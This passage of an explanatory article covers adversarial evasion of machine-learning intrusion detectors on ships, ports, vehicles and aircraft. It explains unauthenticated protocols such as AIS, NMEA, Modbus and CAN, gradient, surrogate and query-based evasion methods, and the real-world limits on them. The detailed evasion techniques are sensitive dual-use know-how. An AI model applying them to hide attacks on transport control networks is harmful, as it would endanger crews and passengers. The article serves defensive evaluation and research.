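# Adversarial Evasion of AI Intrusion Detectors in Shipping, Ports and Other Critical Transport, and Training Against It

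## What does a learned intrusion detector watch on a ship, in a port or in a vehicle?

An intrusion detector is software that watches network traffic or sensor data and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Offices and data centres have used such software for decades. Ships, ports, vehicles and aircraft adopted it later, as their engines, cranes, brakes and navigation instruments moved onto shared digital networks, and much of the research on protecting them now uses machine learning. A learned detector derives its decision rule from training data instead of using rules that an expert wrote. This makes it vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input so that the detector classes an attack as benign. A common countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on such altered inputs with their correct labels. How well evasion and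 adversarial training work depends on what data the detector reads, how it classifies that data, and where on the network it sits.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The older kind of detector compares traffic with signatures, which are written rules that each describe a known attack, for instance by a sequence of bytes. Visky (2025), in *Cybersecurity for Maritime Operational Technology*, argues for building ship detectors on existing open-source programs such as Suricata, partly because they come with tens of thousands of signatures. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as cranes, engines, pumps and valves.) Signatures are fast and accurate on the attacks they describe, but they need constant updating and miss any attack for which nobody has written a rule.

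Learned detectors come in two kinds. The first, a classifier, trains on records already labelled as benign or as an attack. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) gives the example of a detector by Perez and colleagues for Modbus, a protocol that industrial controllers use. The detector passes each packet's source, destination, length and setpoint to a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The forest learns from labelled packets which combinations of these values are associated with attacks, then classifies each new packet. Labelled attacks are hard to obtain because industrial operators rarely have recordings of attacks on their own plant, and staging them can be dangerous. A classifier may also fail on attacks unlike the ones it trained on.

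An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, because it trains on normal behaviour and flags departures from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes each record into a much smaller summary, then tries to rebuild the original. Because it has trained only on normal records, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same principle for spotting failing ship machinery, where the cause is wear rather than an intruder. Another design is the predictor, which forecasts the next reading from earlier ones and compares the forecast with the actual reading. Visky cites one that Smith and colleagues built for a ship's power system. In both designs, the size of the error is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score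 passes a threshold.

This approach is attractive because it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But normal behaviour missing from the training data, such as an unusual manoeuvre or a first call at a new port, can also look like an attack. A high score doesn't reveal its cause either, because, as Wolsing points out, a faulty sensor and a forged message can produce the same false reading.

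### From raw traffic to an alarm

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Research on deep learning-based network intrusion detection methods for smart ships*, built a classifier whose workings are easy to follow. Each record of network traffic arrives as 41 features. Three of them are words (the protocol, the service and a status flag), and the software swaps each word for a number. It then rescales every feature to lie between 0 and 1:

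x′ = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

If a feature ranged from 0 to 500 in the data, a value of 125 becomes 0.25. Without this step, differences in scale between features can slow training and make the neural network less accurate. The network takes the 41 scaled numbers and classifies the record as normal traffic or one of four families of attack. In a working installation, any of the four would raise the alarm.

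An anomaly detector could start from the same 41 numbers. Its output, though, is a rebuilt record x̂, and a typical score is the average squared difference between the two:

s = (1/k) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where k is the number of features. Take a record cut down to three features, (0.25, 0.90, 0.10), which the autoencoder rebuilds as (0.20, 0.30, 0.15). The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.36 and 0.0025, so the score is about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.05 the alarm sounds, and nearly all of the score comes from the second feature.

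Somebody has to choose the threshold. A common method is to score a stretch of normal traffic and set the threshold so that only a small share, say 1%, lies above it. Visky captured traffic on a ship's navigation network and counted about 1,067 packets a second. If a detector scored every packet, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean more than ten false alarms a second. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of roughly one in 3.8 million. Practical systems score longer stretches of traffic and merge related alarms, and most of the traffic Visky measured was radar data. Even so, ship crews have little attention to spare. Wolsing cites research in which existing monitoring systems give them up to a hundred alarms an hour. This makes it tempting to raise the threshold, but each increase leaves more room for an attack to go undetected.

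### Counting the mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can class an attack as benign, which is a missed attack (a false negative), or it can class benign activity as an attack, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Suppose that a detector handles 10,000 records, of which 100 belong to attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records (100) | 90 caught | 10 missed attacks |
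| Benign records (9,900) | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of attacks the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Many papers also give the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this case it is 0.62.

Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a detector would score by never raising an alarm. Because attacks on a real ship are rare, high accuracy is almost no evidence of safety, so recall is the first number to check.

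An average over several kinds of traffic can also mislead, because it can be high even when the detector does poorly on one kind. Lu and colleagues report an overall recall of 99.03% on a benchmark of simulated computer-network traffic that contains no ship protocols. Recall was 80.54% for attacks in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine remotely, the family that matters most on a satellite link to shore. They also count an attack as missed when the model assigns it to the wrong family, so some of the roughly one-fifth counted as missed would still have set off an alarm.

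### Traffic that carries no proof of its sender

Much of the traffic that controls ships, cranes and cars lacks authentication, a check, usually cryptographic, that a message comes from the sender it names. Without it, the receiving device has no formal reason to refuse a forged message. The remaining option is to judge whether the message's content and timing make sense, which an intrusion detector does automatically.

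Ship-to-shore links are the part of a ship's communications most like an office network. They run over satellite, mobile data or port Wi-Fi and carry email, reports, chart updates and remote maintenance traffic. Authentication is available on these links. For example, the administrative network of the passenger ship that Visky examined is part of the company's virtual private network, which encrypts traffic and checks who is connecting. A detector on such a link looks for stolen credentials, malware and scanning, much as it would ashore.

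Instruments on the bridge exchange readings as NMEA sentences, a text format that the US National Marine Electronics Association introduced in the early 1980s for serial cables with one sender and up to ten receivers. Newer ships wrap the same sentences in network packets under a standard called IEC 61162-450. A sample packet in Visky's thesis contains a fixed header, a source label, a running number, a checksum and the sentence `$TIROT,123.45*hh`, which gives the ship's rate of turn. The source label is plain text that any device on the network can copy. The checksum reveals errors caused by line noise, but it doesn't prevent forgery because any device can compute it, and the packet has no signature. Visky wrote attack scripts for this format, and they worked against a commercial electronic chart system.

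Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), every few seconds under way and every three minutes at anchor. International rules require it on all passenger ships and on cargo ships above a certain size. Visky lists four gaps that Kessler and Zorri identified in the protocol: no check that the content is valid, no timestamp, no authentication of the sender and no protection against tampering. A monitoring station once showed thousands of nonexistent ships near the Italian island of Elba. A detector can look for contradictions in the broadcasts. One of Visky's methods exposes false reports by comparing the speed a ship reports with the speed implied by its successive positions.

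AIS positions come from satellite navigation. Receivers compute where they are from faint timing signals, which a nearby transmitter can drown out (jamming) or imitate (spoofing). The open civilian GPS signal carries no authentication. Europe's Galileo system now offers signed navigation messages, but these help only receivers that can check them. A detector can examine either the radio signal entering the receiver or the data leaving it. An autoencoder by Savolainen and colleagues, which Visky describes, examines the radio signal, but many ship receivers cannot accommodate it. Boudehenn and colleagues trained a lightweight anomaly detector on the receiver's output, a stream of NMEA sentences. Their detector is much easier to fit to an existing ship.

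Cranes, conveyors, ballast pumps and engines run on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, compare the readings with a target and send commands to motors and valves. Modbus, one of the protocols that connect them, is widespread on ships, according to Visky. A Modbus request specifies a location in the controller's memory and an action, such as read or write. In its standard form, the protocol does not authenticate the sender. Wolsing distinguishes detectors that watch the network from those that watch the physical process. The first kind relies on the regularity of the control cycle, which makes an extra command or an odd delay stand out. The second kind learns relations that always hold in normal operation. In Wolsing's example, from a water plant, the inlet valve should never be open when the tank is full. A similar rule would apply to a ballast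 tank on a ship. Such a detector can notice the effect of an attack whatever route the attacker took, provided that the sensor readings are correct.

In road vehicles the equivalent is the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Bosch developed in 1985 to save wiring. A modern vehicle may have up to 100 small computers on it, controlling parts such as the engine, brakes and airbags. Each message has an 11-bit identifier and at most eight bytes of data, and every computer on the bus receives it. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025) explains that the bus has neither sender authentication nor encryption, so any computer on it can send messages under another's identifier. Messages with low identifiers take priority, so an attacker can block the bus by flooding it with them. Thieves exploited the missing authentication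 to steal a Toyota RAV4 without a key. They reached the wiring near the headlight and injected messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine.

The broadcast design does help the defender, because a detector on just one of these computers can read all the traffic on its bus. However, the detector often cannot interpret that traffic, because manufacturers keep secret the file that defines what the data bytes mean. A detector developed outside the manufacturer may therefore have to learn from identifiers, timing and raw bytes alone.

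Aircraft use a system similar to AIS called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). They broadcast their identity, position, altitude and velocity by radio to air traffic control and other aircraft, typically updating their position about twice a second. Like AIS messages, these broadcasts are unencrypted and unauthenticated, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can invent an aircraft or send false data about a real one. A detector again has to judge whether the messages are plausible, for example by checking whether successive positions form a track that an aircraft could fly.

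Adding authentication to all these systems would be the more direct remedy, but many of them are old and stay in service for decades. On ships, authorities also certify the onboard systems, so changing them takes a great deal of administrative work. A detector that only listens is appealing largely because it can be installed without altering the equipment it protects.

### Where the detectors would sit

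Lu and colleagues set out a plan for a smart ship that serves for both research and training. It is a proposal, and their paper does not describe a working installation. Their detectors occupy five kinds of position:

| Position | What the detector would watch for |
|---|---|
| Behind the router and firewall, where satellite and other radio links enter | Attacks arriving from outside |
| Border security gateway | Malicious commands and data leaks in ship-to-shore traffic and remote management |
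| Core switch and the main switches below it | Worms, and intruders moving between the crew's network and the ship's service network |
| Navigation systems, bridge workstations and important servers | Changed files, suspicious processes and logins on the machine itself |
| Wireless access points and the switches that connect end devices | Unauthorised devices |

An attacker who comes in over the satellite link and heads for a bridge workstation would pass several of these points. A false satellite position might not raise an alarm at any of them, because it enters through an antenna and the receiver turns it into a well-formed NMEA sentence from the correct device. Visky likewise says that a network detector detects irregular traffic, whereas catching a false position requires extracting the values from the messages and checking them against one another.

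Visky's layout follows the network divisions on a passenger ship, which had separate networks for administration, navigation, propulsion control, cargo handling, passengers' Wi-Fi and the businesses on board. Some of these six networks were isolated from the rest, and the propulsion network sent data to the navigation network over a one-way connection. A single central detector would weaken that isolation, so Visky recommends a small passive detector on each network, with all alarms going to one place on the ship. These detectors have to run on modest hardware and work without help from shore, because the connection may be slow or absent. This limits how large a learned model can be and how often anyone can retrain it.

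### How far operators have adopted them

Large-scale use of intrusion detectors on ships, especially those based on deep learning, is still "relatively scarce and nascent", according to Lu and colleagues, who give no count of ships. In a 2025 literature review, which Visky co-wrote and reprints in the thesis, Vaarandi and colleagues also report low adoption of attack detection at sea. They attribute it to poor awareness, immature risk management and insufficient training. Their review covered academic papers but not industry reports, so it could not measure installations either. Both accounts are informed judgements from 2025, and adoption may have changed since.

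Progress is still likely to be slow, for practical reasons. More than 50,000 ships in service in January 2023 were over 15 years old, according to Visky, and such ships run outdated operating systems that were not designed with cyberattacks in mind. Few ships carry security staff who could investigate an alarm.

Learned monitoring has gone further in maintenance. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point to an earlier review of AI in maritime safety, with case studies from the shipping company Maersk, the classification society DNV and the engine maker Wärtsilä. These systems predict equipment failure, among other things, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues still list operational deployment as an open challenge. Such a system might detect the damage from an attack on an engine, but it was designed for faults such as worn bearings, where no attacker is trying to avoid detection.

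It is harder to tell what intrusion detectors watch in ports. In *Maritime Cybersecurity*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe growing automation of cargo handling and vessel traffic management, which gives attackers more targets. But when they discuss port security, they list "intrusion detection" with fences and barriers as a way to keep people out of the terminal. A port that reports having intrusion detection may therefore have only perimeter sensors and not monitor the network that controls its cranes.

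## How can an attacker make an attack look benign to the detector?

Attackers were evading intrusion detectors before the detectors used machine learning. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. These detectors matched traffic against signatures. A typical signature was a web server request containing the string "phf", the name of a program that attackers were known to exploit.

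The attacks worked because a network detector reads a copy of the traffic and must predict how the receiving computer will handle the original. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds packets that the detector accepts but the target never processes. Every internet packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. An attacker can, for example, set the counter so that a packet passes the detector but expires before it reaches the target. If such packets add stray letters to the request, the detector reads a harmless string while the server receives "phf". Ptacek and Newsham used "evasion" for the reverse case, where the target accepts a packet that the detector has wrongly discarded. The word is now used more broadly and includes insertion.

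Some of these gaps were programming errors, such as a failure to verify a checksum, and were easy to repair. Others persist unless the detector has more information about the network. For instance, when two fragments of a packet overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while several other systems sometimes kept the newer. Without information about which system it is protecting, a detector cannot determine which version of the message the system kept.

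### What changes when the rule is learned

A learned detector can have the same trouble reading traffic, but an attacker can also evade it when it reads every packet correctly. The detector separates benign from malicious records using a boundary fitted to its training examples. Some attacks lie close to that boundary, and some regions on the benign side contain no training examples. If an attacker shifts a malicious record across the boundary, the detector labels it benign. The software is working as its developers built it, so they have no faulty code to correct.

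The altered record is called an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give the wrong answer. It is only useful to the attacker if it is also valid, meaning that it obeys the protocol and the laws of physics and still carries out the attack.

Evasion leaves the detector unchanged, whereas in poisoning the attacker corrupts the training data so that the detector learns a bad rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the two as separate types in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) consider evasion more feasible because poisoning requires access to the training data, which operators often restrict. Poisoning is easier if a detector regularly retrains on recent traffic, because an attacker already on the network can then add to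 the training data just by sending messages.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Suppose that a detector gives each record x a score g(x) and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. The attacker starts from a record that sets off the alarm and looks for a change δ such that

g(x + δ) ≤ 0, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is allowed. The bars ‖ ‖ denote a measure of the change's size. Under the most common measure, the max norm, no feature may move by more than ε. Other measures limit the total distance moved or the number of features changed.

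An invented detector with three features shows how this works. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2:

g(x) = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.4x₃ − 2.0

An attack record of (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) scores 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 2.0 = 0.9, so the alarm sounds. If ε is 0.6, the attacker does best by lowering every feature by the full 0.6, because all three weights are positive. This reduces the score by 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1.08, to −0.18, and the detector classifies the attack as benign.

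Now suppose the first feature is the rate at which the attacker floods a device with messages, and any lower rate would leave the device working. The attacker has to leave that feature unchanged and can lower the score by only 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

| Features the attacker can change | Altered record | Score | Alarm? | Smallest ε that would evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) | 0.90 | Yes | None |
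| All three | (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) | −0.18 | No | 0.5 |
| Second and third only | (2.0, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.30 | Yes | 0.9 |

Holding one feature constant nearly doubles the budget the attacker needs. On transport networks, protocols and physics fix many features, so a test that lets every feature vary freely can greatly overstate the danger.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. An attacker can move three features up or down by 0.6 each in eight ways, and only one of them prevents this alarm. Adding random noise will therefore usually fail, which is why most research on evasion is about finding the right direction.

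### Following the gradient

For a weighted sum, the weights show the attacker which way to change each feature. For a neural network, the attacker can use its gradient, which lists how quickly the output changes as each input feature increases. Developers already compute gradients when they train the network to make fewer errors, but the attacker uses them to change the data instead of the network, so that errors increase. Biggio, Corona and colleagues were among the first to attack trained classifiers this way, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013).

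The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original record and x′ the altered one. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label y, and θ is the model's parameters, such as its weights. The expression ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the loss is flat), so almost every feature moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The correct label for an attack record is "attack", so raising the loss pushes the model towards classifying it as "benign".

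For the invented detector, the formula lowers all three features by 0.6, which is the best possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They tested one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, in which each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

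They also explain why small changes can be enough. If a model has n features and the average size of its weights is m, changing every feature by ε can move the weighted sum by ε × m × n. Suppose a detector had 41 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, like the smart-ship classifier of Lu and colleagues, and that it used a simple weighted sum with an average weight size of 0.5. Moving each feature by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, could shift the score by about 1.0, enough to cancel the 0.9 in the example above, though no single feature would look very odd. The more features a detector uses, the further such small changes can shift the score, provided that the attacker can control those features.

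A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so one large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the record after t steps and α is the size of each step. Π is the projection: whenever a step leaves the set of allowed changes, it moves the record back to the nearest allowed point. With the max norm, this means trimming any feature that has drifted more than ε from its original value. An attacker can build other limits into the same operation, such as a rule that a packet count must be a whole number.

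On the invented detector, steps of 0.2 would bring the score from 0.9 to 0.54, then 0.18, then −0.18, the same score the one-step method reached. Taking several steps helps when the detector's boundary is curved. Mądry and colleagues attacked image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the attacks ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from pictures, where every pixel can be changed slightly in either direction, whereas a network record contains fields, such as the protocol name, that can't be changed by small amounts.

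### Making an attack look normal to an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector has no "attack" label for the attacker to move away from. An autoencoder raises an alarm when it rebuilds a record badly, so the attacker looks for a change that makes the record easier to rebuild. If r(x) is the rebuilt version of x, and k is the number of features, the attacker tries to minimise

s(x + δ) = (1/k) Σ (xᵢ + δᵢ − rᵢ(x + δ))², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

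and succeeds once s falls to the alarm threshold or below. The gradient methods still work, except that the attacker now steps against the gradient of s to bring it down.

The record (0.25, 0.90, 0.10) from the earlier autoencoder example had a score of about 0.12 against a threshold of 0.05, because the autoencoder rebuilt its second feature as 0.30. If the attacker lowers this feature to 0.60 and the rebuilt record stays the same, the squared differences become 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.0025, and the score drops to about 0.03. The detector then raises no alarm, even though the record is still visibly unusual. In practice the rebuilt record would also change, because the autoencoder computes it from the altered input, and the gradient includes this effect.

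An anomaly detector can be harder to evade than a classifier. A record can evade a classifier by looking different from the attacks in its training data, even if it also looks different from normal traffic. To evade an anomaly detector, the record has to be close to normal behaviour as the detector measures it. A loose detection threshold removes much of this advantage.

Researchers have shown both routes against autoencoders. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews an attack in which Costa and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to reduce the reconstruction error of KitNET, a detector made of many small autoencoders. The attack altered all the features at once, without checking that the resulting values could occur together in real traffic. TANTRA, another attack in the review, needs no gradient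 from the detector. It trains a neural network on the timing of benign traffic, then uses it to adjust the timing of malicious packets to match, leaving their contents unchanged. This is easier to carry out on a real network because a sender controls when packets leave.

### What the attacker knows

To use the formulas, an attacker needs the detector's gradient. Only a white-box attacker, who knows the detector fully, including its parameters, can be sure of computing it. A grey-box attacker knows part of the detector, such as the features it uses or its training data. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings and at most sees how it responds.

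Ennaji and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are very unlikely in practice, since even the companies that buy intrusion detectors often don't know how they work. That is a fair reason not to treat white-box results as forecasts, but they are still useful as a worst case. Attackers may learn how a detector works if an employee copies the model or a vendor installs the same one for many customers. Biggio and colleagues recommended testing a classifier against attackers with increasing levels of knowledge, which gives its designer a range of results instead of a single worst-case figure.

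Knowing part of how a detector works can make an attack much more effective. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, ran an older attack called Traffic Manipulator against six detectors. It worked best against Kitsune, the only one whose method of computing features it had been given. Against the other five, its average success rate was between 27% and 58%. The detectors differ in other ways too, so this knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

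### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker without access to the detector can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model. The attacker has full access to the surrogate and can therefore use any white-box method against it. The attacker then sends the examples that fooled the surrogate to the real detector, hoping that they transfer, meaning that they fool it too. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reported that this method reliably evaded the target even when the surrogate had been trained on different data.

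Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer even between models with different designs because models trained on the same task learn roughly the same relation between features and labels. Changing an input in a direction that misleads one model therefore tends to mislead another. Adversarial examples also fill broad regions along that direction, so the attacker doesn't need to hit an exact point. To test this explanation, they made adversarial images of digits against a deep neural network and gave them to a much simpler, nearly linear model. When both models were wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Agreement between the deep network and a third, strongly non-linear model was only 54.3%, so shared linear behaviour seems to explain much of the transfer, though not all of it.

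Surrogates also help against detectors that have no useful gradient. A random forest's output stays flat as a feature changes, then jumps when the feature crosses a cut-off in one of the trees. Ennaji and colleagues review work by Anthi and colleagues, who got around this in an industrial control system by building adversarial examples on a neural network and using them against a random forest and another tree-based detector. According to the review, Anthi and colleagues did not address whether the altered features remained consistent with one another.

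Debicha and colleagues recently tested detectors for the Internet of Things, the sensors, cameras and other devices on ordinary networks. They split two public datasets evenly between a simulated defender and a simulated attacker. Each side trained four kinds of model: nearest neighbours (which labels a record according to the most similar training records), a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost (which builds many trees that correct one another's errors). On unaltered traffic, all of them scored above 90% for precision, recall and F1.

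The attack changes only three features that a sender can control: how long the exchange lasts, and how many packets and bytes the sender transmits. It moves an attack record a step towards the average benign record, pulls any impossible value back into its valid range and checks the result on the surrogate. If the surrogate still flags the record, the attack tries a different combination of the three features or a larger step, up to a limit of ten step sizes. Many records got past the surrogate at the first step. In one dataset, the duration changed by about 0.1 to 1.05 seconds on average, depending on the attack and the model.

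When the researchers passed these records to the defender's models, recall fell as follows:

| Defender's model | Average recall across the four surrogates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 47–51% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 50–55% |
| Random forest | 53% | 49–56% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 53–69% |

The attacker did not need to know which kind of model the defender used, because examples made on a random forest did the most damage to all four models, including the three that were not random forests. The drop in recall also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. For backdoors, which give an intruder continuing access to a machine, recall fell from over 90% to under 10% with every model. XGBoost's recall for distributed floods fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset but only from 96% to 38% on the other.

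These figures probably overstate how well a real attacker would do. Both halves of each dataset came from the same laboratory network, so the surrogate learned from almost the same traffic as its target. A real outsider would have to imitate the target network from public information. Debicha and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is not guaranteed, and Ennaji and colleagues list dependence on similar data as a main weakness of the approach. For a ship, the attacker would need traffic from that vessel or a very similarly equipped one.

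### Learning from the detector's responses

An attacker can also query the detector instead of imitating it. If the detector returns a numerical score, a few queries may reveal a lot about how it computes that score. In the invented example, raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the score from 0.90 to 0.98, so that feature's weight is 0.8. Two more queries give the other weights. The same principle applies to a neural network, but the attacker needs far more queries because such estimates hold only near the record being tested.

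In the harder and more realistic case, the attacker learns only whether traffic got through, because most detectors don't show their scores to outsiders. Liu and colleagues built the NetMasquerade attack for this case. They assume the detector sits in the path of the traffic and drops whatever it classes as malicious. The attacker sends harmless probes with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack. A reply from beyond the detector means the probe got through.

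NetMasquerade has two parts. The first is a language model trained on more than a million flows of ordinary internet traffic, where a flow is the series of packets in one exchange. The model learned to fill in plausible values for hidden packet sizes and delays, much as other language models learn to fill in missing words. The second part uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to choose which packets to alter or where to insert new ones. The reward is higher when a probe gets through, and lower when the flow has changed a lot or the changes would weaken the attack, for example by slowing a flood.

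The researchers tested it on six detectors and 12 kinds of attack, or 72 combinations, with at most ten modifications to each flow. On average, the detectors failed to flag between 91.8% (Kitsune) and 98.8% (Whisper) of the malicious flows. With the same number of random changes to packet timing, the average was between 11% and 22%. This supports the point about direction, because well-chosen changes evaded the detectors far more often than random ones.

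The number of probes matters because the defender could notice any one of them. Against one detector, NetBeacon, the attack reached on average 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues consider this a small load, since a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows a second. Ennaji and colleagues are more sceptical of attacks that rely on repeated queries, because the queries may stand out in the detector's logs. Both views are reasonable for the networks each group considers, but a thousand unfamiliar flows would be much harder to hide on a control network where a handful of devices exchange the same messages all day.

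NetMasquerade also depends on the detector blocking traffic. The passive detectors that Visky recommends for ships would let every probe through, even those that raised an alarm, so the attacker couldn't tell from the replies which probes had been detected.

Ennaji and colleagues tried to evade the detector without using its replies. They made small random changes to network traffic and watched for changes in the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They then used statistical tests to pick out the traffic features that seemed to cause these effects, including flow duration and the number of bytes and packets per second. When they altered those features, the recall of a random forest trained on simulated office-type traffic fell from 97% to 44%.

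The result is weaker than it looks. Precision also fell, from 97% to 48%, and overall accuracy fell to 48%. If the test contained equal numbers of benign and attack records, as these figures suggest, the detector went from about three false alarms per 100 benign records to about 48. The detector had not changed, so the experiment must have altered the benign records too, which an intruder trying to stay hidden would have no reason to do. The label "black-box" is also doubtful. An outsider may be able to measure delays, but processor load and memory use are normally visible only to someone with access to the machine running the detector, and an intruder with that much access may be able to switch the detector off.

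## What makes evasion harder on a real transport network?

Many evasion methods alter features, the numbers that a detector computes from traffic. An intruder can't edit these directly and has to send packets or forge sensor readings that produce the desired numbers, and the attack must still do its damage. Many changes that fool a detector in a laboratory can't be produced by real traffic.

### From a row of features to real traffic

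Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, give the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. Each connection sends a packet every 20 to 30 seconds, because the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30. Suppose that a detector records the shortest and longest gaps between packets as two features. An evasion method that shifts both numbers could produce any of these rows:

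| Shortest gap | Longest gap | What would happen on a real network |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The connection stays open and the attack works |
| 18 s | 32 s | The server closes the connection before the late packet arrives |
| 26 s | 24 s | Nothing, because no traffic can have these gaps |

All three rows might fool the detector, but only the first is a valid adversarial example. The second row describes traffic that is possible but no longer does any harm, so a format check alone would not rule it out.

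Features are also linked. If an attacker pads packets with extra bytes, the total size, the average packet size and the bytes per second all change together. In a framework described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. These changes can undo much of the attacker's progress. In the invented detector with weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, lowering the second feature by 0.6 cuts the score by 0.36. If the same change to the traffic raises the third feature by 0.6, it adds 0.24 back to the score, which cancels two-thirds of the reduction.

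Some features depend partly on the victim. Bytes per second, for example, includes the server's replies, which the attacker can influence only through the packets it sends. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforced eight arithmetic relations between features during its attacks, but acknowledges that some altered records may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

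In transport, physics further limits what an attacker can plausibly report. Suppose a ship is travelling at 12 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a minute, and an attacker wants its reported position to be a nautical mile further along its track. Making the change within one minute would imply a speed of 72 knots. Adding 0.01 miles every minute would imply 12.6 knots, which would pass a check with a one-knot tolerance, but the full mile would take 100 minutes. The delay gives the crew more time to notice a mismatch with the radar. Messages on a car's CAN bus are very short, so an attacker has even less to adjust.

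### How many published attacks respect these limits?

Vitorino and colleagues list 26 evasion methods that researchers have used against network intrusion detectors, and mark only five as potentially able to respect the constraints of a real network. Two of the five come from image recognition and change only a few features, but they choose the new values freely, so most of the resulting traffic would still be harmless or impossible. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are among the other 21. This assessment covers the methods as published, and an attacker can add constraints to some of them.

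*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven common attacks on malicious records from NSL-KDD, a benchmark of ordinary computer-network traffic, and discarded every result that contradicted itself, such as a record marked as using two transport protocols at once. Up to 80.3% of an attack's adversarial examples were invalid. For most of the attacks, removing them cut "severity", the measure of damage to the classifier, by 52% to almost 100%.

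The filter did not test whether the remaining records would still carry out an attack, so the true share of useless examples may be higher. But the methods were not given the rules their examples broke. An attacker who builds in those rules from the start can do better, as Debicha and colleagues did by changing only features that a sender controls.

Practice has improved unevenly since 2023. Some newer attacks, such as NetMasquerade, alter packets instead of features. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that two studies of universal perturbations (single changes that work on many records) ignored protocol rules, while a later one took the links between features into account. But Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, still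 applied the two standard gradient methods to rows of 30 scaled features, including a flow's identifier and timestamp. Their random forest lost 73 percentage points of accuracy when changes were limited to the smallest size tested, but this result is weak evidence of what an intruder could send.

Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered features without checking them against protocol rules. They describe the result as a weakness of the model, not as proof that an attacker could generate traffic with those features.

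### Concealing damage to a physical process

The founding study of evasion under realistic limits for detectors that read sensor data is about water distribution: *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020). The intruder in this study is already disrupting the pumps and valves and wants to hide the effects. Programmable logic controllers send sensor readings to a supervisory computer, which passes them to an autoencoder that looks for anomalies. The intruder intercepts readings on their way to that computer and replaces them with false ones.

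The study sets four requirements for such an attack:

- It must work when the attacker can change only some of the readings, because different controllers handle different parts of a plant.
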